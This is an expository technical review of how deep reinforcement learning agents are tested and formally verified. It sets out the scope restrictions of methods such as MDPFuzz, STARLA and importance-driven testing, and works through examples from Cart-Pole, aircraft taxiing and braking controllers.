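# Scope restrictions in testing and verifying deep reinforcement learning agents

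## What is tested, and what a scope restriction is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, control robots and steer simulated cars, often very well. But an engineer can learn almost nothing about how an agent will behave in a new situation by reading its network's weights.

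Engineers check trained agents by testing and verification. Testing means running the agent on chosen cases to find failures. Verification means proving that a property holds for every case in a defined set, or bounding the probability that it fails. Both kinds of method have conditions. One method works only if the agent chooses from a short list of actions, another only if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, and nearly all assume that the rules of the environment won't change. Some papers state these conditions explicitly, while others only imply them through notation, where a reader can easily miss them.

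### The decision problem

Cart-Pole is a small control task used as a benchmark in much of this research. The agent pushes a cart left or right along a straight track to keep the pole on top of it from falling. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the agent earns one point for every time step the pole is upright. A run ends when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, or after 200 steps.

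The usual mathematical model for tasks like this is the Markov decision process. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, define it by several parts, of which four matter most:

- States, S. In Cart-Pole these are all the combinations of the four numbers.
- Actions, A. Cart-Pole has two, push left and push right.
- Transition probabilities, P(s, a, s′): the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
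- Rewards, R(s, a): the reward that the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The full definition also includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives a reward k steps in the future a weight of γᵏ.

A policy is the trained rule the agent uses to pick its action. It is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, so it can be written π(s) = a. In deep Q-learning, a common method, a Cart-Pole agent has a network that takes in the four numbers describing the state and outputs an estimate of future reward for each of the two pushes. The agent makes the push with the higher estimate.

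The agent's observation at each step may contain less than the full state. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) models this with a function from states to observations. It mentions gravity, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole as Cart-Pole settings that a tester can change, and none of these is among the four numbers in the agent's observation. A tester who doubles gravity therefore changes the task, but the agent can't observe the change directly. These settings, together with the starting positions and speeds, make up the environment configuration, which the tester chooses before the run.

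One run from a starting state to an end state is an episode. Its probability is a product:

Pr(episode) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₀, a₀, s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₁, a₁, s₂) × …

where μ(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀. Several common restrictions amount to simplifications of this product. With a deterministic policy, every π in it is 0 or 1. If the environment also responds in only one way to each action, every P is 0 or 1 too, and each starting state leads to exactly one episode. Now let the policy be stochastic, with some probability for both pushes at every step. From a single starting state the agent then has up to 2²⁰⁰ sequences of pushes open to it, about 10⁶⁰ (most of them drop the pole early, admittedly). P also carries no date. The formula uses the same transition probabilities at step 3 and at step 180, and the same ones next year as today, which is what makes the environment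 stationary.

### Testing, and two kinds of verification

A test needs a case to run and an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the resulting episode passes. Test results depend heavily on the oracle. Zolfagharian and colleagues count a Cart-Pole episode as faulty only if the cart runs past the 2.4-unit border, because that could cause damage, and they treat a fallen pole as a normal ending. Their trained agent kept the pole up for an average of 124 steps out of 200, so many of its passing episodes would presumably have failed under an oracle that also counted a fallen pole as a fault.

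Passing test episodes does not prove that an agent will behave correctly in cases that nobody ran. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) present a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters a system's inputs to look for crashes. They concede that it cannot find every crash-triggering input or establish that an agent is correct. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that when a search for failures lacks a proper notion of coverage, passing tests give no assurance of safety.

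Landers and Doryab describe a verification method as one that either guarantees a property over an infinite set of inputs or produces a counterexample. A weaker kind of verification gives only probabilities. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, deep statistical model checking, which runs the policy repeatedly inside a formal model of the task to estimate the probability that the property holds, with a statistical bound on the error.

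Step-wise verification checks single decisions, without considering what happens after them. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the problem using the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unacceptable outputs. The policy violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X. For Cart-Pole, X might contain every state with the cart near the centre and the pole leaning well to the right, and Y the outputs that rank "left" above "right".

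Closed-loop verification, which Marzari and colleagues call multi-step, checks the agent together with its environment. A typical property is that a system starting from any state in a set X₀ never enters an unsafe state. In Cart-Pole, the unsafe states would be those with the cart past the border, and the verifier would need a model of how the cart and pole move.

The two kinds of check can disagree in both directions. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run. An experiment by Pang and colleagues illustrates the reverse, because a simulated car usually recovered from steering commands that a step-wise check could have flagged. They ran a driving agent that had won one track of a competition in the CARLA simulator 1,000 times from random starts, for ten seconds (100 decisions) each, and forced the steering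 hard left or hard right at randomly selected moments. No runs ended in a collision when 1 percent of the decisions were corrupted. The collision rate was 2.3 percent with 10 percent corrupted and 11.5 percent with 50 percent corrupted.

Closed-loop results are closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but they take far more computation. Landers and Doryab explain that verifying t consecutive calls of a network with n nodes is like verifying one network with t·n nodes, which raises the worst-case effort from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n). For a toy network of 20 nodes, that means about a million cases for one decision and 10⁶⁰ for ten. This is probably a large part of the reason that only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' table of verification tools work over several steps. There are still no standard benchmarks for those three.

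### Restrictions, experimental limits and operating conditions

A scope restriction is a condition that the agent or the environment must meet for a method to work or for its result to hold. An invalid result is more dangerous than a method that fails to run, because it is harder to notice. A procedure that has to compute something for each available action in turn will visibly fail when the action is a steering angle anywhere between −30 and 30 degrees. In other cases, the method runs to the end and returns an invalid result. For example, importance-driven testing, the method of Pranger and colleagues, deletes from its model every action that the policy did not choose when queried. If the agent chooses at random, the method could declare a state safe after deleting a dangerous action that the agent takes one time in ten.

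A limit on where a method has been applied is a scope restriction, rather than just a limit of the experiment, if some step of the method fails outside it. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its test-selection method on four miniature Atari games. No step of the method depends on particular games such as Asterix or Breakout, so this is a limit of the experiment that further experiments can remove. Zolfagharian and colleagues likewise ran their method, STARLA, on only two small control tasks. But STARLA also requires discrete actions, which is a scope restriction. They adopted this requirement because it makes the search operators easier to define and shrinks the space of possible episodes. Removing it would require redesigning the operators, and further experiments on discrete tasks would not be enough.

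A product's stated operating conditions are separate from a scope restriction. When Pang and colleagues tested a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance, they kept all aircraft below 1,100 feet per second, which is within the system's normal range. That limit narrows the set of cases worth running but doesn't affect which agents MDPFuzz can handle. Operating conditions matter to a scope restriction only when they extend beyond it, for instance when a car will drive for years in traffic that keeps changing but the test result holds only for fixed transition probabilities.

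Many restrictions first appear in the definitions. Zolfagharian and colleagues and Pranger and colleagues both define the policy as a function from states to actions, which excludes random choice, though both also state this restriction in the text. Betten and colleagues define the transition function as returning a single next state. Pang and colleagues do the same, in the same passage where they call the process stochastic. In their review, Mazouni and colleagues describe the network's output as a probability distribution over actions and then have the agent always take the most probable one. None of these works gives the transition function a time index.

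### Applicability and coverage

Applicability is the range of agents and environments that a method can handle. Coverage is the share of an agent's possible behaviour for which the method yields a result within a given budget. A scope restriction reduces applicability and usually increases coverage for the agents that remain.

Extending testing to stochastic agents means learning much less about each agent from the same budget. Zolfagharian and colleagues count their testing budget in executed episodes, and in one of their Cart-Pole comparisons it came to 6,941. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, each episode shows whether the agent fails from one starting configuration, so the budget covers 6,941 configurations. If the policy is stochastic and the tester runs each configuration 30 times to get a rough failure rate, the same budget covers 231 configurations, about 3 percent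 as many, and gives an estimate for each instead of a definite answer.

Coverage also depends on the environment, even when the method stays the same. Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz on each of five systems for 12 hours. It tried about 531,000 altered starting states in a simple navigation game, 162,000 for the aircraft network, and only 3,500 for the driving agent that had won the CARLA competition track, because a detailed driving simulator is slow. A user who knew only that MDPFuzz could be applied to all five systems would have little idea how thoroughly it had searched each one.

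The two quantities tend to trade off against each other, but a clever design can partly avoid this. MDPFuzz accepts both discrete and continuous actions because it changes only the starting state, not the actions. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may therefore miss bugs that only a change in the middle of an episode would expose.

A method can also gain coverage by giving up certainty. Marzari and colleagues report how much of the region of unsafe inputs different tools mapped. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact method mapped all of it in 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method, ε-ProVe, mapped 90.5 percent in 0.65 seconds with an error of 0.02 percent. On Cart-Pole, three approximate methods mapped between 75.5 and 76.8 percent in 2 to 32 seconds. These figures are step-wise, so they refer to single decisions and don't measure how many episodes go wrong.

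High coverage also does not necessarily mean finding many faults. MDPFuzz uses a statistical model to favour starting states whose episodes differ from earlier ones, and Pang and colleagues reported that this guidance led to more crashes. However, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that the version without this coverage model did better in most cases. Testers need different measures for finding failures to repair and for judging how much of the agent's behaviour remains unexamined.

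### What five published works state

The table compares four testing methods with the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues used for verification tools. "Stated" marks what a paper says about scope. "Implicit" marks what follows from its definitions or procedure but is not listed as a condition. The units in ReLU networks, which appear in the last row, pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero.

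| Method | Input | Actions | Policy | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARLA, Zolfagharian and colleagues | Implicit: states that a tester can alter realistically | Stated: discrete | Stated: deterministic. Implicit: gives a value for each action | Stated: random, with rewards that are neither binary nor noisy. Implicit: stationary |
| MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues | Stated: discrete or continuous states | Stated: discrete or continuous | Stated: deterministic or stochastic | Stated: valid, solvable starting states. Implicit: one next state per action; stationary |
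| Importance-driven testing, Pranger and colleagues | Stated: finite set of states | Stated: finite set | Stated: deterministic, without memory | Stated: known transition probabilities. Implicit: stationary |
| Multi-policy test selection, Betten and colleagues | Implicit: states that the simulator can restore | Implicit: discrete | Stated: stochastic policies take their likeliest action | Stated: any, with a key that fixes the randomness. Implicit: stationary |
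| Verification benchmarks, Marzari and colleagues | Stated: bounded sensor noise. Implicit: short lists of numbers | Stated: discrete | Stated: fully connected ReLU networks. Implicit: deterministic | Stated: open-loop, so no response to the action |

The last column is the most uniform. All four testing methods rely on a stationary environment, but none of the four papers lists this as an assumption. The verification benchmarks leave the environment out, so the issue doesn't arise. Authors state their assumptions about actions and policies much more openly, perhaps because violations of those are hard to overlook.

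Betten and colleagues' method requires a simulator with suitable controls, although they call it compatible with any reinforcement learning environment. Each of their test cases consists of a state and a key that determines all the pseudo-random events that follow, and only a simulator can supply both. Nobody can put a physical robot back into an exact earlier state and replay the same gusts of wind.

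The narrowest of the four testing methods gives the strongest result. Pranger and colleagues require a finite model with known probabilities, and they obtain upper and lower bounds on safety for every state in it. MDPFuzz requires far less and returns a list of crashes. The definitions suggest this tradeoff between scope and strength of result, but four methods are too few to establish a pattern.

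Reviews of the field suggest that a wider sample would look similar. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, 57 percent of them from 2023 and 2024. It finds that research concentrates on single agents, robustness and safety. The main challenges it lists include randomness, which makes fault detection inconsistent, and the habit of validating methods on simple tasks.

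The earlier review by Mazouni and colleagues covered 18 papers from 2018 to early 2023 and noted each method's assumptions. Its notes show that methods avoiding one requirement often impose another. A verification method based on predicate abstraction, which groups states by yes-or-no properties, needs the network's weights, a formal model of the task and a list of those properties from the user, and most of its optimizations work only for ReLU networks. ProVe, which tracks intervals of values through the network, also needs the weights but not a model of the task. A third method, which uses Bayesian optimization to look for counterexamples, treats both the network and the simulator as black boxes, but the user has to set a maximum episode length.

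Gross and colleagues describe existing automated methods as limited to selected environments, testing scenarios and learning algorithms. Their own tool, Gimitest, is meant to apply more widely. It wraps around a simulator and lets testers plug in the testing method of their choice, for one agent or several. The simulator must provide two standard functions, one that starts a new episode and one that advances it by a step.

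## Input types: state vectors, images and histories

In this research, "input" can mean either the observation that the policy reads or the environment configuration that the tester chooses. A method can restrict one and leave the other unrestricted.

Pang and colleagues used MDPFuzz on two driving agents in the CARLA simulator that steer from camera images. The fuzzer changed the starting positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and the simulator rendered the camera images from those, so the fuzzer never altered an image directly. To judge whether an episode differs from earlier ones, MDPFuzz fits probability distributions to the sequence of states, each of which was a list of 17 numbers in the CARLA experiment. MDPFuzz can therefore test agents that read images, as long as the simulator can also provide a compact numerical description of the scene.

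Step-wise verifiers have the opposite restriction. Their scope depends heavily on the observation size and the type of network, but not on the environment configuration, because they don't model an environment.

In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) handle both kinds of input separately within one method. For an underwater robot that has to dock in a cage, they put an interval around its observations to allow for sensor noise, and compute bounds on every path it could take from a small region of starting states. They also estimate how often each starting region comes up in use, and weight the regional results by these frequencies to get the probability of a crash per random start.

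### Step-wise verification of short state vectors

Step-wise verification works best when the observation is a short list of numbers. The user specifies a set of unsafe outputs and a minimum and maximum value for each input number. The verifier propagates these bounds through the network layer by layer to get a range that is certain to contain every output those inputs can produce.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, present whiRL, a verifier for policies that run computer systems, and explain it with a toy network small enough to check by hand. With inputs x and y, and with ReLU turning negative values into zero, the network computes:

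a = ReLU(x + 2y + 1)

b = ReLU(−5x + y + 2)

c = ReLU(−2a + b + 1)

d = ReLU(3a + b − 3)

output = c − 2d

Let x and y each range from −1 to 1. Then a lies between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 8. Propagating these bounds through the next layer puts c between 0 and 9 and d between 0 and 17, so the output lies between −34 and 9. If outputs of 10 or more are unsafe, this proves that none of the infinitely many inputs in the box produces an unsafe output.

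Suppose instead that outputs below −30 are unsafe. The computed range now overlaps the unsafe set, so the result is inconclusive. The bounds are too loose because they treat a and b as independent. An output of −34 would need a = 4 and b = 8 together, but a reaches 4 only at x = 1 and b reaches 8 only at x = −1. The true outputs run from about −19 to 4, so the network is safe. Verifiers tighten the bounds by splitting the box. Splitting it at x = 0 gives lower bounds of −28 and −24 for the two halves, both above −30.

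An overlap alone therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe. If the whole range lies inside the unsafe set, every input in the box is a violation, but a policy with only a few bad inputs would not meet that condition. Under the formal definition in Marzari and colleagues' survey, this method reports a violation only when the whole range is unsafe, which is too narrow if taken literally. To show that a policy with few bad inputs is unsafe, a verifier has to produce one of them, and exact solvers search for such an input directly. Eliyahu and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that the toy network's output is always positive: at x = y = 1, the output is −18.

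In the worst case, splitting produces exponentially many pieces. Marzari and colleagues note that even finding a single violation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works on every network. Enumeration, which finds all the inputs in the box that lead to unsafe outputs, is harder still, but it is more useful to an engineer who wants to know where to retrain. The table gives Marzari and colleagues' comparison of enumeration methods on VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance), Cart-Pole, and Dubins rejoin (in which a simulated aircraft has to join another in formation).

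| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region mapped | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cart-Pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cart-Pole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cart-Pole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
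| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, omitting a tenth of the unsafe region made the computation about 21,000 times faster. This is very useful for collecting retraining examples but poorly suited to certifying that no unsafe inputs remain. The comparison has no exact result for Cart-Pole or Dubins rejoin. Marzari and colleagues say that exact methods don't scale to larger networks and often run out of memory.

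All of these tasks have short inputs. If the range of each input number is divided into ten parts, Cart-Pole's four numbers give 10⁴ cells to check. Agents that play Atari games commonly read four stacked greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which gives 10^28,224 cells. A verifier that splits ranges only where it has to would avoid most of these cells, but the whole space would still be unmanageable. For images, it is feasible to check only a very small box around one particular image, to verify that slight changes in the pixels don't change the action.

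### Changing pixels and changing scenes

Small boxes around images poorly represent how camera images vary in practice. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that pixel noise misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway. These changes alter many pixels in a coordinated way. If every pixel can vary independently, nearly all the images in the box are speckled versions of the original that a working camera would be very unlikely to produce, so a failure on one of them may never happen in use.

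DeepRoad, a tool that Mazouni and colleagues review, makes more natural alterations by using a trained image generator to add rain or snow to driving scenes. It reports an error if the network's output changes. It needs training images that show the same driving situations in different weather.

Pang and colleagues raise two objections to altering images in this way. First, an agent sees a continuous series of frames, and a change to the surroundings in one frame may not fit the frames before and after it. Second, a changed output is often harmless. In one run, they forced the steering from almost straight (0.02) to a right turn (0.5) after two seconds, and the car was soon driving normally again. In their larger forced-steering experiment, the car collided in only 11.5 percent of runs even when half of the decisions were corrupted. The wrong commands in that experiment went left or right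 at random, so they probably partly cancelled out. A camera fault that always pushed the car the same way could be considerably worse.

MDPFuzz avoids impossible scenes by changing only the starting state and letting the simulator produce everything that follows. It works as follows:

1. Sample starting states at random for two hours, and measure how much the total reward changes when each one moves slightly. Starts with a large change get priority.
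2. Pick a start, add a little random noise to it, and check that the result is valid and that an ideal agent could avoid a crash from there.
3. Run the episode. If it ends in a crash, save the start as a failure.
4. Otherwise, keep the altered start for further changes if it earned less reward than its parent or if its sequence of states was unlike the earlier ones.

Comparing a new sequence with 1,000 old ones would take 54 seconds. The probability model takes a quarter of a second, however many old sequences there are.

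In 12 hours of searching, averaged over three runs, the tool found 162 crashes of the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, 136 of the aircraft network and 81 in a cooperative navigation game. For the CARLA agent, the two hours of random sampling beforehand had found only one. These counts aren't failure rates, because the search is designed to steer toward failures, and a later replication casts doubt on how much the search for unfamiliar sequences contributes. After Pang and colleagues retrained the aircraft network on some of the crashes, a new 12-hour search found 29, down from 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts stayed the same.

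Pang and colleagues tested the camera-based agents only on images produced by different vehicle positions. They did not vary roads or buildings, and they expect that doing so would require hand-made templates for each environment. A driving agent that fails at an unusual junction could therefore pass all of these tests.

### Proofs through a modelled camera

Proving something about every image a camera could produce requires a mathematical definition of that set, and none exists. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of all images with a car five metres ahead. The contents of that set depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

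Katz and colleagues got around this by replacing the camera with a second neural network. Their case is a small aircraft, a Cessna 208B, taxiing down a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing supplies an image that they shrink to 8 by 16 pixels. A network estimates from it how far the aircraft is from the centreline, p, and how far its heading is off, θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. (This controller didn't come from reinforcement learning, but the method carries over to ones that did.)

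They trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 simulated runway images. In this kind of network, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. Their generator takes p, θ and two numbers that stand for everything else that can vary, such as which part of a centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that maps these four numbers to a steering angle, with the 128 pixels as an internal layer.

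The rest is closed-loop verification on a two-dimensional state. Katz and colleagues divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the possible steering angles over all images the generator could produce, then calculated which cells the aircraft could occupy after the next step. Dividing the range of each of the 128 pixels in the same way would have given about 10^270 cells. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading is reasonably straight, and that from headings within 10 degrees it settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The results were inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft pointed outwards.

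The proof covers the images that the generator can produce, which may not include everything the camera would see. Katz and colleagues measured the gap by finding the closest image the generator could make to each training image. This can reveal that the generator failed to learn part of its training data, but not which conditions were missing from that data, and all 10,000 images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 after noticing that the generator produced odd artifacts near the limits. This was sensible, and their measure of fit barely changed, but it shows that the modeller decides which images the proof has to cover.

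The earlier method computed the steering range for a whole cell and combined it with the worst position in the cell, even if the two never occur together. It also rounded the result up to whole cells after every step, so errors accumulated. Cai and colleagues improved the calculation by joining the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network and chaining several copies of it to cover several steps at once. On the taxiing problem, the old method's final set of reachable states was 175 percent larger than theirs. They also applied their method to an emergency-braking system with 24 times as many image values, for which the old method could not prove any state safe.

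The braking system does contain a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A perception network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a 32 by 32 image, and the policy sets the brakes from that estimate and the car's speed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports results for the greyscale version, with the starting distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues had proved 2,669 cells safe, found failures in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. Much of the gain came from also working backwards from the collision states. Their verification took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, nearly all of it on the cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

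This result is complete, but it applies to a rather poor camera model. The greyscale GAN scores 0.449 on structural similarity to unseen simulated frames, where 1 is a perfect match. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the braking GANs get the average brightness of the scene right but lose its structure. Their own image generator, which they call a stochastic world model, scores 0.823 on the colour version of the task. Using it, they had decided about 82 percent of the cells after 550 hours, and they estimate that deciding all of them would take about 3,600 hours.

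The extra inputs to Akinwande and colleagues' generator are also easier to interpret, because they are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. A GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather conditions a proof over their full range covers. Akinwande and colleagues' proof is conservative because it lets the physical quantities change freely from one frame to the next, which is more variation than real daylight would produce.

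To get the colour result, they had to replace the original perception network, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one that is easier to bound. In about 10 hours of computing, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates were off by an average of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network. An engineer who wants a proof is therefore under pressure to choose the less accurate network.

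*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler model that generates exactly one image for each state. With the same verifier and starting regions, its sets of reachable states were between 2 and 637 times smaller than those obtained with a GAN, and its images were closer to the real ones. Some of the reduction probably comes from proving less, because a model with one image per state leaves out variation in light and weather. According to the paper, the method is likely to have difficulty with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

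In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) build the camera model from geometry, without training data. They treat a runway as two straight lines and calculate which pixels each line crosses in an ideal pinhole camera. They write this calculation as a ReLU network with hand-set weights and attach it to a landing controller. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, verification took an average of 76 seconds per region of the state space. At that rate, their full grid of 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours on one machine.

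The camera network needs 68 units per pixel for each line, or about 17,000 units per line at this resolution. At 84 by 84 pixels, it would need 480,000 per line. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit of verification tools at tens of thousands of units. The model also includes only the runway lines, with no image noise.

Later geometric work relaxes some of this. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, prove a bound on the error when a network estimates a camera's position from its view of a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign. Their method allows a limited number of wrong pixels and other objects in the scene. The bound holds only while the whole sign is in view and the camera stays within a set range of positions. It also excludes viewpoints that are far apart but give the same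 image, as can happen with symmetrical signs. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles much more complex scenes, stored as sets of soft coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, and bounds the colour of every pixel over a range of camera positions. A proof built on it would presumably apply to the scene as stored, and would need redoing if an object were added.

None of these approaches yet gives a closed-loop proof for a real camera on a real road or runway. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. Proofs about the model are stronger than tests within it because they cover every image it can generate, but someone still has to test the model against real images.

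### Histories and memory

A single observation often leaves out something that matters. Dong and colleagues mention a small robot whose distance sensor reaches 3.15 metres. A wall four metres ahead and an empty hall look the same to this robot. Step-wise verification can cover both cases with one check, because a policy without memory takes the same action in each. A closed-loop verifier has to follow both possibilities until the wall comes into range.

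Many agents make up for missing information by using past observations. The simplest way is to include a fixed number of them in the input, as Atari agents do with four stacked images. Aurora, an agent that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet, reads the most recent values of three network statistics, such as how quickly delays are growing. Each new input is the previous one shifted by one step, with one new entry for each statistic. Eliyahu and colleagues build this rule into whiRL, which leaves far fewer sequences to search. Without the rule, a verifier would also consider sequences in which past observations change from one step to the next, and could report failures that can't happen.

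Recurrent policies are harder to check because their actions depend on an internal memory, which the network updates at every step, as well as on the current observation. Marzari and colleagues define a violation for such a policy as an unsafe action that follows from the current observation and some feasible memory state, meaning one that a real sequence of events could have produced.

It is difficult to work out which memory states are feasible. A driving policy's memory might have one unit that is high when the car's last turn was to the left and another that is high when it was to the right. A verifier given only the range of each unit will include the case where both are high, although no drive could lead to it. If the policy does something dangerous in that case, the verifier raises a false alarm. Checking too few states is worse. Testing the policy only with its memory blank, as at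 the start of an episode, shows nothing about how it acts a minute later.

One solution is to unroll the network, which means making one copy for each time step and passing the memory from copy to copy. The result has no loops, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. Mazouni and colleagues review one such tool, RNSVerify. It covers a limited number of steps, needs a model of the environment that is linear or nearly so, and scaled badly in its own experiments. Another solution is to divide the memory into a finite number of states, but these multiply as quickly as the cells in an image. Ten levels for each of 64 memory units would give 10⁶⁴ states. whiRL excludes recurrent networks.

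Memory is much less of a problem for testing. If every episode runs from its beginning, the agent's memory is built from events that actually occurred, so it is always feasible. MDPFuzz's probability model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, but with a recurrent policy it also depends on the agent's memory. That could make the search less efficient, but any crash it found would still be real. Testers who start from the middle of an episode, as Betten and colleagues do, would have to restore the agent's memory along with the simulator's state.

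### Do safety-critical controllers read short inputs?

A common defence of the restriction to short state vectors is that important controllers read a few numbers that other software has extracted from the sensors, rather than raw images. Eliyahu and colleagues make a careful version of this argument for computer systems. Experts choose the inputs by hand, so the networks can be small, and it is easier to state what the policy should do and to predict how an action will affect the next input. They list 13 such systems, nine of which have networks with fewer than 400 neurons.

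The evidence is good for the systems it covers, such as those that schedule jobs and stream video. Some safety-critical controllers also fit the description, including the aircraft collision-avoidance network that Pang and colleagues tested, which has five inputs. But the defence is false as a general statement about safety-critical control, because the driving agents in the same study read camera images. One of those agents had won a competition track for agents that used only a camera.

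Even where step-wise verification applies, it is less reassuring than it sounds. The braking policy takes only two inputs, distance and speed, so a step-wise verifier should be able to check it easily. But the distance comes from a network that processes an image, and a proof about the policy alone shows only that it brakes correctly for the distance it receives. If the perception network outputs 30 metres when the obstacle is 10 metres away, the car crashes even though the proof holds. Dong and colleagues call treating observations as accurate and unbiased "an unacceptably strong assumption" in safety-critical use.

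Their own remedy, an interval around each observation, depends on how reliable the interval is. For a simple sensor, the manufacturer may be able to supply a reliable one. For a perception network, an average error such as the 0.17 metres above isn't enough, because a proof needs a limit that the error never exceeds. The certified estimates of Santa Cruz and colleagues provide such a limit, but so far only for known flat objects in full view. If verification leaves out the images, the hardest part of most camera-based systems remains unverified.

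## Discrete and continuous actions

In these methods, a discrete action space is a finite list of actions from which the agent picks one at each step. Cart-Pole has two actions, push left and push right. In a continuous action space, the agent chooses one or more real numbers within limits, such as a steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees and a throttle setting. A mixed space combines the two, so a vehicle controller might pick a gear from a list and set the throttle anywhere between 0 and 1.

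A deep Q-network has one output for each action it can choose, so a tester can read the estimated value of every action at once. A network for continuous control usually outputs the action itself. If it outputs 12.4 degrees, the tester learns nothing about how good 11 or 20 degrees would have been. Some training algorithms for continuous control also produce a second network that estimates the value of any one action at a time, but a tester can't query it for all of the infinitely many possible actions.

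The difference between discrete and continuous actions matters more for some methods than for others. STARLA, the search method of Zolfagharian and colleagues, relies on a finite list of actions in several steps. Verifiers mostly just need the property written differently, and methods that search for difficult starting conditions can ignore the actions.

### How STARLA searches

STARLA is a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its most promising candidates. The candidates are episodes, recorded as sequences of states and actions. On Cart-Pole it works like this:

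1. Run the agent from 1,500 random starting states. These episodes form the first population.
2. Add 611 episodes from the agent's training, mostly late ones because they are closer to its final behaviour. Sort all the recorded states into groups according to the agent's action values. Then train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict whether an episode is faulty from the groups it passes through.
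3. Score each episode on three things: its total reward, its predicted probability of a fault, and how certain the agent was about its actions. The search favours low reward, high fault probability and low certainty.
4. Splice episodes together. Pick a random point in one episode, find another that passes through the same group, and swap everything from that point on.
5. Now and then, alter a state slightly, for example by tilting the pole, and run the agent onward from there.
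6. Keep the best episodes and repeat for up to ten generations. At the end, run the surviving episodes and keep the failures that the agent can actually reproduce.

Splicing is cheap because STARLA doesn't simulate the spliced episodes until the end. But it works only if the two episodes really do match at the join, which is the job of the grouping rule. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if

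⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of future reward for taking action a in state s, d is the bucket size, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Zolfagharian and colleagues used a bucket size of 1 for Cart-Pole. If the values for pushing left and right are (3.2, 4.7) in one state and (3.9, 4.1) in another, both pairs round up to (4, 5), so the states share a group, and the agent pushes right in both. If the agent chose a steering angle instead of one of two pushes, grouping states this way would require comparing values for infinitely many actions.

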